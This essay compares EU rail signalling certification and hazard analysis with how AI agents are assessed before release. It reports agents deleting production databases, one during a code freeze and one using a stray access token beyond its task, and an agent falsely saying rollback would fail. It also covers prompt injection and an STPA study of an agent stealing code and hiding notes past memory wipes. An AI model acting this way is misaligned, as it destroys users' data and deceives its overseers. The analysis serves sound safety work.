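# Rail signalling certification and the pre-deployment assurance of AI agents

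## How signalling systems and AI agents are approved for use

A railway signalling system keeps trains apart and stops them from moving onto an unsafe route. In Europe, a railway may not run trains under a new system until the builders have analysed the hazards (the conditions that can lead to an accident), argued in writing that the system is safe, submitted that argument to an independent assessor, and tested the installed equipment on site.

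Developers of AI agents also review them before release. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. The developer decides when the agent is ready, mostly under the developer's own rules. A deployment gate is the point at which a developer or user decides whether an AI system may go into use or gain new powers. The railway procedure is one candidate for a stricter gate, but an awkward one, because it grew up around equipment whose behaviour engineers specify before they build it.

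### What signalling does, and why a stopped train is safe

Steel wheels grip steel rails weakly, so a passenger train travelling at 160 km/h needs roughly a kilometre to stop. That is often further than the driver can see, and the driver cannot steer around an obstacle. Railways therefore divide a line into sections, admit one train at a time to each, and use signals to show the driver whether the next section is free. Junctions add another danger because the points (the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another) may be set the wrong way for an approaching train or move beneath it.

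The interlocking is the part of a signalling system that blocks any combination of signals and points that could cause a collision or derailment. When, for example, a signaller asks for a route from platform 2 to the main line, the interlocking checks that every section along the way is clear and that no other route crosses it. It then moves the points, waits for detectors to confirm their position, locks them, and only then lets the signal show "proceed". If the signaller asks for a crossing route in the meantime, the request has no effect. Victorian railways did this with notched metal bars under a row of levers. Later railways used relays and then computers, but the logic has stayed much the same. Engineers can still write it out as a table with one row per route and test it row by row.

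A signal protects a train only if the driver sees and obeys it, so the European Train Control System (ETCS) enforces limits automatically. Trackside equipment sends the train a movement authority, which specifies how far it may go and at what speeds. An onboard computer uses the train's braking power to calculate the maximum permitted speed at each point, and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds it. The authority reaches the train through transponders between the rails in ETCS Level 1 and by radio in Level 2.

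All this equipment can break, so signalling engineers design it to stop trains when it does, because if every train stops, no train can run into another. A stopped train is their safe state, a condition that preserves safety after a fault. In the classic track circuit, a small current runs through the rails of a section and holds up the armature of a relay. When a train enters, its axles divert the current, the armature falls under its own weight and the signal turns red. A flat battery, a cut cable or a broken rail has the same effect, so these faults delay trains without endangering anyone.

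Stopping a train does not always make it safe. The train may be in a burning tunnel, and passengers stranded for hours in summer heat have climbed out onto the track. After a long failure, staff have to move trains by spoken instruction, with much less protection than usual. Stopping is still safe in the great majority of cases, but an AI agent may have no safe response as simple as that. An agent that halts halfway through rewriting a customer table can leave half the records in the new format and half in the old. Halting is then safe only if the database can undo the unfinished work.

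### The European standards and their present editions

CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, sets the rules for developing such equipment. Its standard EN 50126 covers the life of a railway system from first idea to scrapping. Part 1 sets out a process for managing reliability, availability, maintainability and safety (RAMS) together. Part 2, as summarised in the Estonian edition, EVS (2017), gives methods for deriving safety requirements for a whole system, dividing them among its parts and assigning safety integrity levels. These four levels determine how low a function's dangerous failure rate must be and how rigorously engineers must develop the function.

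EN 50129 applies the scheme to electronic signalling equipment and prescribes the form of the safety case, the documented demonstration that a system meets its safety requirements. EN 50716 covers the software. Together the standards are the railway counterpart of IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics. A supplier that complies with them does not also have to show compliance with IEC 61508.

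Two of the four have changed recently. CENELEC approved a new EN 50129 on 20 April 2026 and published it in May. CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026) requires national standards bodies to adopt the new edition by 31 May 2027 and withdraw conflicting standards, including the 2018 edition, by 31 May 2029. The revision adds requirements and guidance on safety qualification tests, software tools and cybersecurity. It also gives Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1, its own column in the tables of development techniques.

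CENELEC's *EN 50716* (2023) replaced both EN 50128, the signalling software standard that much of the older literature cites, and EN 50657, which covered software on board trains. The deadline for withdrawing both older standards was 30 October 2026, and the Slovak standards office's edition of *EN 50716* gave the same date. EN 50128 is therefore no longer current, though a lot of equipment in service still has certificates that refer to it.

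A standard can keep its legal effect after a standards body withdraws it. When a supplier follows a standard listed in the Official Journal of the European Union, authorities presume that the equipment meets the essential legal requirements the standard covers, according to the Commission decision in Europalov's *Samtrafikkevnen på jernbanenettet* (2023). This is called a presumption of conformity. The Estonian standards body withdrew its copy of the older signalling standard, EVS (2018), on 2 June 2026, but that edition keeps the presumption until the list in the Official Journal changes. Until then, a supplier may be legally safer following the old edition than the new one.

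CENELEC concedes in the introduction to EN 50716 that nobody knows how to prove a fairly complex safety program free of faults, and that mistakes in its specification and design are especially hard to rule out. The standard therefore relies on modular design, checks after each phase, documents that an auditor can follow, control over every change, and testing and assessment by people who did not write the software. The objection that nobody can prove an AI model safe thus applies, at least in part, to railway software too. The more important difference between the two is whether developers can write down what the system should do.

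The wording of these standards affects what they would cover outside the railway. In November 2024 CENELEC amended the definitions in EN 50126-1. *EN 50126-1:2017/A1:2024* (2024) now defines an accident as an unintended event or series of events that results in harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The international vocabulary from which CENELEC adapted the definition also includes "loss of a system or service". If an agent erases a company's order records and nobody is hurt, it is debatable whether that counts as an accident under the amended definition. Railway engineers would probably treat it as an availability problem. A company that borrows the method would have to decide at the outset that lost or corrupted data counts as harm, since otherwise the hazard analysis could find no hazards.

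### The twelve phases

EN 50126-1 divides a system's life into twelve phases, and the Slovenian edition, SIST (2018), sets objectives, activities and deliverables for each. *A safety Lifecycle Example*, a set of course notes on the 1999 edition, plainly describes the work within the phases, and its description fits the current scheme with small adjustments. The 1999 edition had fourteen phases because it counted performance monitoring and modification separately.

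Suppose a railway wants a computer interlocking for a country junction. In phase 1, concept, the project team learns enough about the junction and the proposed equipment to plan the later work, and reviews the safety performance of earlier systems. Phase 2, system definition and operational context, must set the system's boundary by stating which points and signals belong to it, what it connects to, what traffic it will handle and under what conditions. This phase also produces the safety plan, which sets out the later safety work. Analysts need the boundary before they can start phase 3, risk analysis and evaluation. In this phase they list the hazards, such as points that move under a train, judge the risk of each, and open the hazard log, a running record of the hazards found, the decisions taken and the state of each remedy.

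Phase 4, specification of system requirements, turns those findings into a statement of what the whole interlocking must do and how safely it must do it. Phase 5, architecture and apportionment of system requirements, divides the requirements among the parts, such as the central computer, the point controllers and the links between them, and sets the criteria for later accepting each part. In phase 6, design and implementation, designers create the hardware and software and must show that each part meets its share of the requirements. The supplier also drafts a generic safety case in this phase, which covers the product regardless of where it is used.

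Phase 7, manufacture, must deliver a production process that consistently makes units like the ones the designers checked. In phase 8, integration, engineers assemble the parts and install them at the junction, and the arrangements for supporting the system begin. Phase 9, system validation, tests the assembled system, together with any outside measures on which safety depends, such as a speed limit, against the requirements from phase 4. According to the course notes, this phase also includes commissioning and preparing a safety case for this particular junction. In phase 10, system acceptance, someone assesses the safety case and the evidence behind it and decides whether to accept the interlocking for service.

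The remaining phases run for decades. In phase 11 (operation, maintenance and performance monitoring), the railway collects safety statistics to check that the interlocking still performs as assumed in the safety case. Phase 12 (decommissioning) calls for another hazard analysis, because removing an interlocking while trains still run past it is itself dangerous.

Real projects are less orderly than this. If a hazard turns up during installation, people go back to the requirements. CENELEC also does not impose a single way of organising software work, and an annex to EN 50716 illustrates iterative models alongside the traditional waterfall. Even when work is repeated, the requirements exist before the tests, so a test can show that the system does not meet them. Developers of large AI models work in nearly the opposite order. They train a model, run evaluations to discover what it can do,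 and then decide much of what they will permit it to do.

### Who accepts, who approves and who certifies

CENELEC wrote EN 50129 for suppliers, railway duty holders, assessors and safety authorities. The supplier designs and builds the equipment and usually writes the safety case. A railway duty holder, such as a train operator or the company that manages the track and signals, is legally responsible for running part of the railway. The assessor, a person or body independent of the project team, judges whether the system meets its safety requirements and is fit for its purpose. The safety authority is the state's regulator. The Railway Safety Directive (European Union, 2016) requires every member state to have one, along with a separate body to investigate accidents.

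The rail industry distinguishes between acceptance, approval and certification, which people outside it tend to use interchangeably. Acceptance is the decision by the duty holder, as the user, to take a system into service on its own railway. Approval is permission from an authority under the law. Certification is a statement by a certifying body that a product conforms to a standard. EN 50126 and EN 50129 cover the evidence for such decisions, but the law sets the approval procedure. Parts 1 and 2 of EN 50126 contain no rules for certifying products.

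Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, distinguishes three kinds of safety case in its template: one for a generic product, one for a generic application (a typical way of using the product) and one for a specific project. Only the project-specific case can support authorisation or acceptance, so a supplier may have a flawless generic product case for its interlocking computer and still not be permitted to control any points with it.

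Generic safety cases save work because once one country has accepted a generic product, another can rely on that result. CENELEC's examples of such products include axle counters, point machines and fail-safe computer platforms without application software. This practice is called cross-acceptance, and CENELEC explicitly limits it to generic products and applications. A particular junction always needs its own safety argument because its layout and traffic are specific to it.

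Railway certification also covers organisations. Before a train operator can start operating, it must show that its safety management system, its documented way of controlling risks, is good enough. According to the *Compendium on safety and interoperability* (Europe's Rail, 2020), the certificate lasts at most five years. During that time, the national authority supervises the operator, and the operator must monitor itself.

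This division of labour clears up a confusion about AI agents. An engineer might ask an agent to merge duplicate customer records in a company's production database, the live store of its customers, orders and payments. The agent reads the table definitions, writes a query, runs it, looks at the result and decides what to try next, perhaps dozens of times before it reports back. Because it has write access, a mistaken deletion takes effect at once.

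The agent is in that position because the developer released the underlying model and the company gave the agent its credentials. In railway terms, the model is something like a generic product, the developer is the supplier, and the company is the duty holder, with a specific application that nobody else has examined. The developer cannot know which tables matter or whether last night's backup worked, and the company knows little about how the model behaves under unusual instructions. On a railway, the project-specific safety case brings these two kinds of knowledge together, but a company installing an agent has no obligation to produce anything similar.

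### How frontier developers decide on release

When deciding whether to release a model, the leading developers follow their own documents, which they call safety frameworks. The basic mechanism is a capability threshold. A developer names an ability that would make severe harm much easier, tests each new model for it, and requires stronger safeguards once a model has or nearly has that ability.

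The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" in one of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it launches a model that has reached one of these levels, and it extended the practice to some large internal deployments. The safety case is deliberately borrowed from safety engineering, but the people who make it and the people who accept it work for the same company.

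When it began in 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the nearest equivalent in AI to the approval required for railway signalling. Anthropic committed to withholding a model, and pausing training if necessary, whenever its safeguards fell short of the model's abilities. In the third version, of February 2026, the company dropped the unilateral commitment to pause and put more weight on published safety goals and regular risk reports. One argument for the change is that a pause by one company achieves little while its competitors carry on. The change also shows the weakness of letting applicants set their own approval requirements, since they can then change them. A signalling supplier that found the requirements too expensive could lobby CENELEC or the regulator, but it could not rewrite them itself.

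All three frameworks concern very large harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An agent that wipes one company's order history does far less harm than that, so a model can pass every threshold and still be a poor choice for the job.

The system card is more relevant to the company's problem. A developer publishes this report with a new model to give the results of its tests for dangerous abilities, resistance to misuse and unwanted behaviour. Some of the tests bear directly on the database agent. For example, OpenAI's cards for its Codex coding models have covered whether a model avoids destroying a user's data. Such a score is useful evidence about the generic product, but it comes from the developer's test environment. A company would still have to ask how closely its own database,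 permissions and instructions resemble those in the test.

### What the law requires before release

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra ones for models that pose systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers providers a way to meet them. Signatories write a safety framework, assess each systemic-risk model against their own risk criteria, and promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also send a model report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, normally by the time the model reaches the market, but they do not need its agreement to launch. Control comes mainly after release, through the Commission's power since August 2026 to fine providers and to have models restricted or withdrawn.

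California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers, defined as those that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

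New York came closer to making safety a condition of deployment. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's model, in which developers publish frameworks and report incidents. Under the amendments, developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

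A rail regulator must approve a signalling system before it enters service, but none of these laws gives a public authority that role for AI models. A developer who publishes the required documents on time may release the model, and an official who finds them unconvincing can act only after the release.

### Railway equipment under the AI Act

The AI Act also applies to AI inside physical products, but it treats railways differently from most industries. Annex I lists existing product laws in two sections. Makers of products covered by Section A, which include lifts and toys, must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI directly. Railway equipment falls under Section B, which lists the directive on rail interoperability, and very little of the Act applies directly to products in that section. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical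 rules under the rail directive. The requirements will therefore reach a learned component in a train (a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules) through railway law and the authorities that already enforce it.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, leaves that route in place. It amends the AI Act and the regulations on civil aviation and machinery, but not the rail directive. It also lets the Commission switch off AI Act requirements that duplicate product rules, but only for Section A.

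The regulation narrows the definition of a "safety component", on which the high-risk label often depends. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. It expressly excludes systems that serve only user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience. By that test, a camera system that detects people on the track is a safety component, but software that advises drivers how to save energy is not.

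The test depends on the provider's stated purpose, not on what could go wrong. A railway analyst instead asks which hazards a piece of equipment could cause, whatever its maker intended. The database agent, for example, has no safety function under the new definition because its purpose is automation, even though it can destroy years of the company's data in seconds. It would count as high-risk only if the company used it in one of the fields that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment or credit scoring.

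Even there, the provider would do most of the judging. A draft European standard for the Act, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. EN 50126 does not set safety targets for particular railway applications either. But a signalling supplier has to convince an assessor, a duty holder and often an authority that its targets are strict enough. For most of the fields on the Act's separate list, by contrast, the AI provider may check its own conformity.

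## Finding hazards and setting tolerable rates

Safety targets on a railway apply to particular hazards, so analysts have to find the hazards first. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out the EU's procedure for doing so, as part of a common safety method for changes to the railway. Whoever proposes the change, typically the railway duty holder, carries out the analysis, and an independent assessment body checks it. Minor changes do not require the full procedure.

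### Hazard, cause, accident and risk

Suppose a signal shows "proceed" while a train is standing on the track beyond it. This is a hazard, and it leads to an accident only if another train hits the standing one. The next train may be an hour away, or its driver may see the tail lights in time to stop.

The causes are whatever made the signal wrong. Rust or crushed leaves on the rails may insulate the standing train's wheels, so the train no longer diverts the track circuit's current. The interlocking's route table may contain a mistake. A technician rewiring a signal near Clapham Junction in London left an old wire loose. In December 1988 the wire touched its former terminal, the signal showed "proceed" with a stationary train ahead, and 35 people died.

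Risk combines how often accidents cause harm with how severe the harm is. A false "proceed" signal is the same hazard on a main line at 160 km/h as in a siding at walking pace, but the risks are very different.

Engineers set their targets at the hazard because the equipment has no influence beyond that point. A signalling supplier can control how often the signal is wrong, but not how many trains run or how alert the drivers are.

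### From the system's boundary to a list of hazards

The analysis starts with the system definition. The regulation requires it to list the system's boundary and interfaces, the safety measures already in place, and the assumptions that limit the assessment. For the signal, the boundary might include the track circuits, the interlocking and the lamp, but exclude the driver and the train's brakes.

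Next, a team with wide expertise looks for "all reasonably foreseeable hazards". A common technique is to take each function in turn and ask what happens if it is missing, wrong or late. EN 50126 has a narrower stated purpose, which does not include cataloguing every trivial hazard. Risktec's *CSM-RA and EN 50126* attributes the difference to perspective, since the EU method covers the whole railway, including changes to its organisation, while EN 50126 suits a supplier developing a product without knowing exactly how customers will use it.

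To keep the work manageable, the European Commission lets the team set aside hazards whose risk is so small that further measures would be unreasonable. These hazards stay in the hazard log with a written justification, which the assessor can challenge, and their combined risk may not exceed a defined share of the overall risk. Hazard logs still grow long. UNISIG, a consortium of signalling suppliers, maintains the *ETCS Hazard Log* (2022), which runs to 279 pages.

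### Three ways of accepting a risk

The proposer can show that a risk is acceptable in any of three ways, and the assessment body may not dictate which.

One way to show that a risk is acceptable is to follow a code of practice, a written set of rules known to control the hazard. The code must be widely recognised in the railway industry, or the proposer must justify it to the assessor. If the code covers the hazard, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis.

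The proposer can also compare the new system with a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. The two must have similar functions and interfaces and work in similar conditions. Where they differ, the proposer has to show that the new system is at least as safe.

Explicit risk estimation is compulsory only for hazards that existing rules and experience do not cover, so the very low tolerable rates for which railway safety is known apply to those remaining hazards.

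Explicit estimation can be qualitative or quantitative. Quantitative estimation includes a consequence analysis, which traces what may follow from the hazard. Suppose one in ten false "proceed" signals ends in a collision, and in the other nine no train comes or the driver stops in time. If the railway will tolerate 10^-10 such collisions per hour, it can tolerate ten times as many false signals, so the tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest rate at which the hazard may occur, is 10^-9 per hour.

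Since an amendment in 2015, the European Commission's regulation has also offered ready-made design targets for failures of electronic systems:

| Most credible result of the failure | Target per operating hour | One device running continuously would fail about once in |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident: many people affected, multiple deaths | 10^-9 | 114,000 years |
| Critical accident: very few people affected, at least one death | 10^-7 | 1,140 years |

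Once a system meets its target, the proposer does not have to reduce that risk further. The targets apply where a failure can lead to the accident without anything else going wrong. If a safeguard outside the system could still prevent the accident, such as a second device that would stop the train, the proposer may use a looser target after showing that the result is just as safe. On a railway with 10,000 devices that all only just met the stricter target, a dangerous failure would still occur about every 11 years.

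Jovicic (2017), in *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems*, explains for the EU's rail agency that the targets apply only to random hardware failures, which have physical causes such as wear. They do not measure the safety of a whole railway. For systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or code, the regulation requires a development process whose rigour matches the target. Safety integrity levels define that rigour.

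### Dividing a rate among functions

The railway's part ends with the list of hazards and their tolerable rates, according to *Railway applications*, a CENELEC report on allocating safety requirements. The supplier then designs the architecture, analyses the causes of each hazard, and gives each function a share of that hazard's tolerable rate, called the function's tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR).

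Suppliers often use a fault tree for this, a diagram with the hazard at the top and the failures that could produce it below. If any one of several failures is enough, their rates add up, so the shares must not exceed the THR in total. If two independent channels both have to fail, the combined rate is much lower, approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × (t₁ + t₂)

where λ is each channel's rate of dangerous failure and t is the time before someone or something detects the failure and makes the system safe. Two channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with detection after one hour, together fail at a rate of 2 × 10^-10 per hour. The formula is worthless if one cause can disable both.

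The main hazard in ETCS is that a train exceeds the safe speed or distance that the system has received. UNISIG (2023) allows the onboard equipment to cause this hazard at a rate of 1.0 × 10^-9 per hour, and allows the same rate for the trackside equipment that a train passes on a typical one-hour journey. Of each allowance, 0.67 × 10^-9 is for the equipment's own functions and 0.33 × 10^-9 is for its part in sending messages between train and track. The onboard functions, the trackside functions and the transmission therefore each have a third of the 2 × 10^-9 total.

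Some individual failures have limits far below the target for the whole onboard system, and others have limits far above it. The onboard radio equipment may let through a corrupted message at a rate of 10^-11 per hour. The limit for failing to detect a group of transponders is 10^-7, a hundred times looser than the whole-system target. This is acceptable because the onboard computer usually stores the position of the next group and reacts if nothing appears there. UNISIG sets separate limits for the driver's display for when ETCS is not supervising speed and distance. A false speed reading may occur at 7.4 × 10^-7 per hour, and a missing warning at 10^-4.

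These figures depend on assumptions about the journey, the radio link and the driver. They also leave out mistakes by drivers, signallers and maintenance staff that ETCS was not designed to catch.

### Drawing a boundary around a database agent

The agent from the previous section merges duplicate customer records and has write access to the company's production database. Several agents with that kind of access have already destroyed data. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a freeze meant to prevent any change to production systems.

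A case from April 2026 is more useful for the question of boundaries. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While working on an unrelated task, the agent found an access token in a file on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a deletion command. The token gave access to everything in the account.

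An analyst who based the boundary on the agent's official connections would have missed this route. On a railway, someone usually has to install a cable or change a configuration to create a new interface to the interlocking, but an agent that can run commands gains a new interface whenever someone leaves a password where it can find it.

The list of interfaces and assumptions that the regulation requires is still useful, because a search for stored credentials would have turned up the token. But the company cannot rely on the description staying accurate, so it has to enforce the boundary, for instance by running the agent on a separate machine with a token that works only for the tables it needs.

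### Few hazards, many causes

The ETCS analysis suggests a way to list an agent's hazards completely, even though the agent can issue any statement the database accepts. Its main hazard fits into a sentence because it describes the state of the train and leaves out how the train got there. A similar list for a database, which an analyst could defend to an assessor, might have four entries: needed data is gone and nobody can restore it, data is wrong and nobody has noticed, people can see data they have no right to see, or the database is unavailable.

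The causes of a hazard are harder to list. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 5 that destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show in October. Both cases involve the same hazard, lost data, but a list of causes based on one would not necessarily have included the cause of the other.

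An agent's failure is also difficult to explain afterwards, whereas engineers can examine a faulty relay on a workbench. When Lemkin questioned the Replit agent about the deletion, it said it had panicked at empty query results. A model produces such an answer in the same way as any other text, so the answer is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

### Undo in place of a safe state

Stopping the agent does not restore tables it has already deleted, so the nearest substitute for a safe state is being able to reverse the damage. Before the PocketOS incident, anyone who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API. Railway also recovered all of PocketOS's data, although the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

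Undo works well against deletion, but less well against a wrong price that goes unnoticed for a month while new orders rely on it. It cannot recall a payment or a customer list that has already been sent. People also have to know that undo is available. In the Replit case, Fortune reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit later improved its rollback system and began automatically separating development databases from production ones. A company should not rely on the agent that caused the damage for information about backups.

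### Attackers

Railways do not quantify the risk of sabotage. UNISIG limits its targets to random errors in transmission because "the rate of malicious attacks cannot be estimated". It relies on a cryptographic code to protect against forged radio messages, provided the operator can show that it keeps the keys secret.

The database agent is more exposed because it reads text written by strangers. A customer could use the address field to enter an instruction to export the whole table, and the agent might follow it. This attack is called prompt injection. Cryptography does not prevent it, because the message does come from the customer. A language model receives data and instructions as one stream of text, and no known method reliably separates them. The company can leave attackers out of the calculation, as the railway does, but it has to protect itself by limiting what the agent can do.

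### The missing frequency data

A company could try each of the three ways of accepting risk, but codes of practice are the most useful. Database administrators have long had rules to keep test and production systems apart, grant as few rights as possible and store backups elsewhere. These rules address the weaknesses in the Replit and PocketOS cases. But they were written for people and scripts, so an assessor would want evidence that they also control an agent.

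Finding a reference system is harder. A human administrator is the obvious candidate, but Abdelwahab argues that people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and sometimes make things worse. An older agent would be a closer match, if any had a long record in the same conditions.

That leaves explicit estimation. Suppose the company will tolerate one irrecoverable loss of data in 100 years, and the agent performs 200 tasks a day, or 73,000 a year. If backups work 99 times out of 100, the company can tolerate one destructive error a year, or one in 73,000 tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the agent meets this rate, the company would need to test it on about 220,000 representative tasks without a single destructive error.

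If backups work only 90% of the time, the requirement tightens to one in 730,000 tasks and the test becomes ten times longer. The European Commission requires that minor changes in the assumptions not produce significantly different requirements. This estimate would probably not meet that condition, because few companies know how reliable their backups are to within a few percentage points. Improving backups is still a good use of money, because raising their success rate from 99% to 99.9% relaxes the requirement on the agent tenfold.

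Incident records from other deployments cannot yet supply a hazard rate. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. These cases show that the hazard is real, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks agents performed in the same period and how many accidents went unreported.

A good average could mislead as well. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) points out that railways set targets for new equipment partly from historical failure rates, and that this makes less sense for machine learning. A learned component can do well on average but perform badly every time in some rare kind of situation. An agent that errs once in 73,000 tasks overall might err whenever two tables have similar names. A company with such tables would then see a far higher error rate than the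 agent had in testing.

### Hazards without a failed part: STPA

Fault trees usually start from parts that fail, but in the PocketOS case the token was valid and the host's interface carried out the command as designed. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is meant for accidents of this kind. Analysts use it to look for ways in which people and machines can lose control of a process even when every component works.

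In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried the method on an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might smuggle out the company's secret code. The scenario came from an existing sketch of a safety case. Mylius listed the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then mapped who or what gives commands to whom. For each command, the analyst checks whether it could cause a hazard if it is missing, is given, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons this might happen.

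Mylius worked through four examples of unsafe commands. In the first, the security team detects a theft but delays the shutdown, because managers want the research finished and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. In the second, the agent gradually persuades a human auditor that its suspicious work is harmless, and nobody gives a second opinion. In the third, a command to wipe the agent's memory fails and nobody notices, because nothing confirms the wipe. In the fourth, the agent keeps information through a memory wipe by hiding notes in files it is allowed to edit.

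The original sketch did not make these causes explicit, but it was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same things. The paper makes a good case for using a structured search rather than the expert workshops and internal discussions mentioned in developers' safety frameworks. However, Mylius does not test another method on the same system, so the paper does not show that STPA is better than the techniques railways already use.

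Finding hazards need not take much work. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

The four questions fit the database agent well, as the command "grant access" shows. If the command is missing, the agent cannot do its job. PocketOS's token was much too broad and lasted too long, since it was still valid when the agent came across it. Lemkin's agent had access at the wrong time, during a freeze. The analysis leads to practical requirements, such as tokens that expire when the task ends and a freeze that the database itself enforces. It helps find hazards and their causes, but it does not produce a rate, so it does not help decide what rate is tolerable.

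### Capability thresholds and quantified AI risk

The capability thresholds in AI developers' frameworks resemble only the first half of the railway's reasoning. They identify the gravest dangers, much as the EU regulation classes failures as catastrophic or critical. But the regulation also sets a tolerable rate for each category, while the frameworks mostly require safeguards that the developer judges sufficient.

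A threshold also does not measure how often people will misuse the ability or how often the safeguards will fail, and nobody can divide it among the parts of a system. But it needs no accident statistics, so a developer can act on it before the first accident. Mylius describes such thresholds as tripwires for threats with very high damage potential, and they may be the best available tool for threats without a history.

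In a February 2025 framework from the non-profit SaferAI, Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed that developers first decide how much risk they will tolerate, in terms of likelihood and severity, and then use that to set both the capability thresholds and the required strength of the safeguards. Railways use a similar method to derive the requirement for a single function from a tolerable accident rate.

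In December 2025 SaferAI followed with nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage. The estimates come from experts and from AI systems' benchmark scores, and a simulation combines them into a range of expected losses.

Mylius raises the objection that data on severe AI risks is sparse and quantitative methods can break down for unprecedented events, so expert judgement may be more appropriate. A railway engineer would add that these models have to estimate how often people attack, the one quantity that UNISIG declines to estimate. Records of ordinary cybercrime go back decades, so the objection is weaker there than for an AI system escaping its developer's control, of which there are almost no records.

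Defenders of numerical estimates can reply that releasing a model implies some view of the risk anyway, and that a written estimate is easier to criticise than an unwritten one. They have a point, especially when the aim is to compare safeguards, since an error common to both estimates may cancel out. An estimate must be much more accurate if a model passes or fails on the absolute figure. The EU regulation's requirement for robust results would be a sensible minimum here too: an estimate that changes by a factor of ten when one expert replaces another should not decide a release.

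## What a safety integrity level promises

The supplier divides a tolerable hazard rate among functions. Each function's share is its tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR), which the supplier looks up in a table to find the function's safety integrity level (SIL). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé et al., 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, gives the bands for the four levels. CENELEC assigns Basic Integrity to safety-related functions with a TFFR of 10^-5 per hour or higher.

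| Level | TFFR per hour | A function running continuously may fail dangerously about once in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10^-9 to below 10^-8 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10^-8 to below 10^-7 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10^-7 to below 10^-6 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10^-6 to below 10^-5 | 11 to 114 years |
| Basic Integrity | 10^-5 or higher | 11 years or less |

A safety integrity level limits only dangerous failures. A signal that sticks at red delays trains but does not count towards this limit. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, warned that suppliers who ignore this distinction overspend.

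A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a function, so one train can have several. On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking and the control of train speed are SIL 4, while door control is SIL 3. CENELEC does not allow a SIL for a working procedure, so a rule that an administrator must approve every deletion cannot have one, even if it makes a database much safer.

The company with the database agent would tolerate one irrecoverable loss of data in 100 years, or about 1.1 × 10^-6 per hour. Without backups, avoiding destructive commands would be a SIL 1 function. With good backups, the limit is one destructive error a year, about 1.1 × 10^-4 per hour, and the function drops to Basic Integrity. In *SILs and Software*, Bishop (2005) complained that the SIL bands left out legitimate safety-related systems in this range, and suggested starting the lowest software band at 10^-3. Basic Integrity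 now covers the range but has no upper limit, so a function that may fail once a decade gets the same grade as one that may fail once a week.

### Random and systematic failures

A supplier that claims a safety integrity level (SIL) for a function promises that it has calculated that random failures will stay within the band for that level, and that the developers have used the methods prescribed for that level to prevent systematic failures.

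If a memory chip in an interlocking computer wears out and corrupts the record of which routes are locked, that is a random failure. The supplier knows from component data roughly how often such chips fail and how many of those failures the computer's self-tests catch, so an engineer can calculate the rate of undetected failures.

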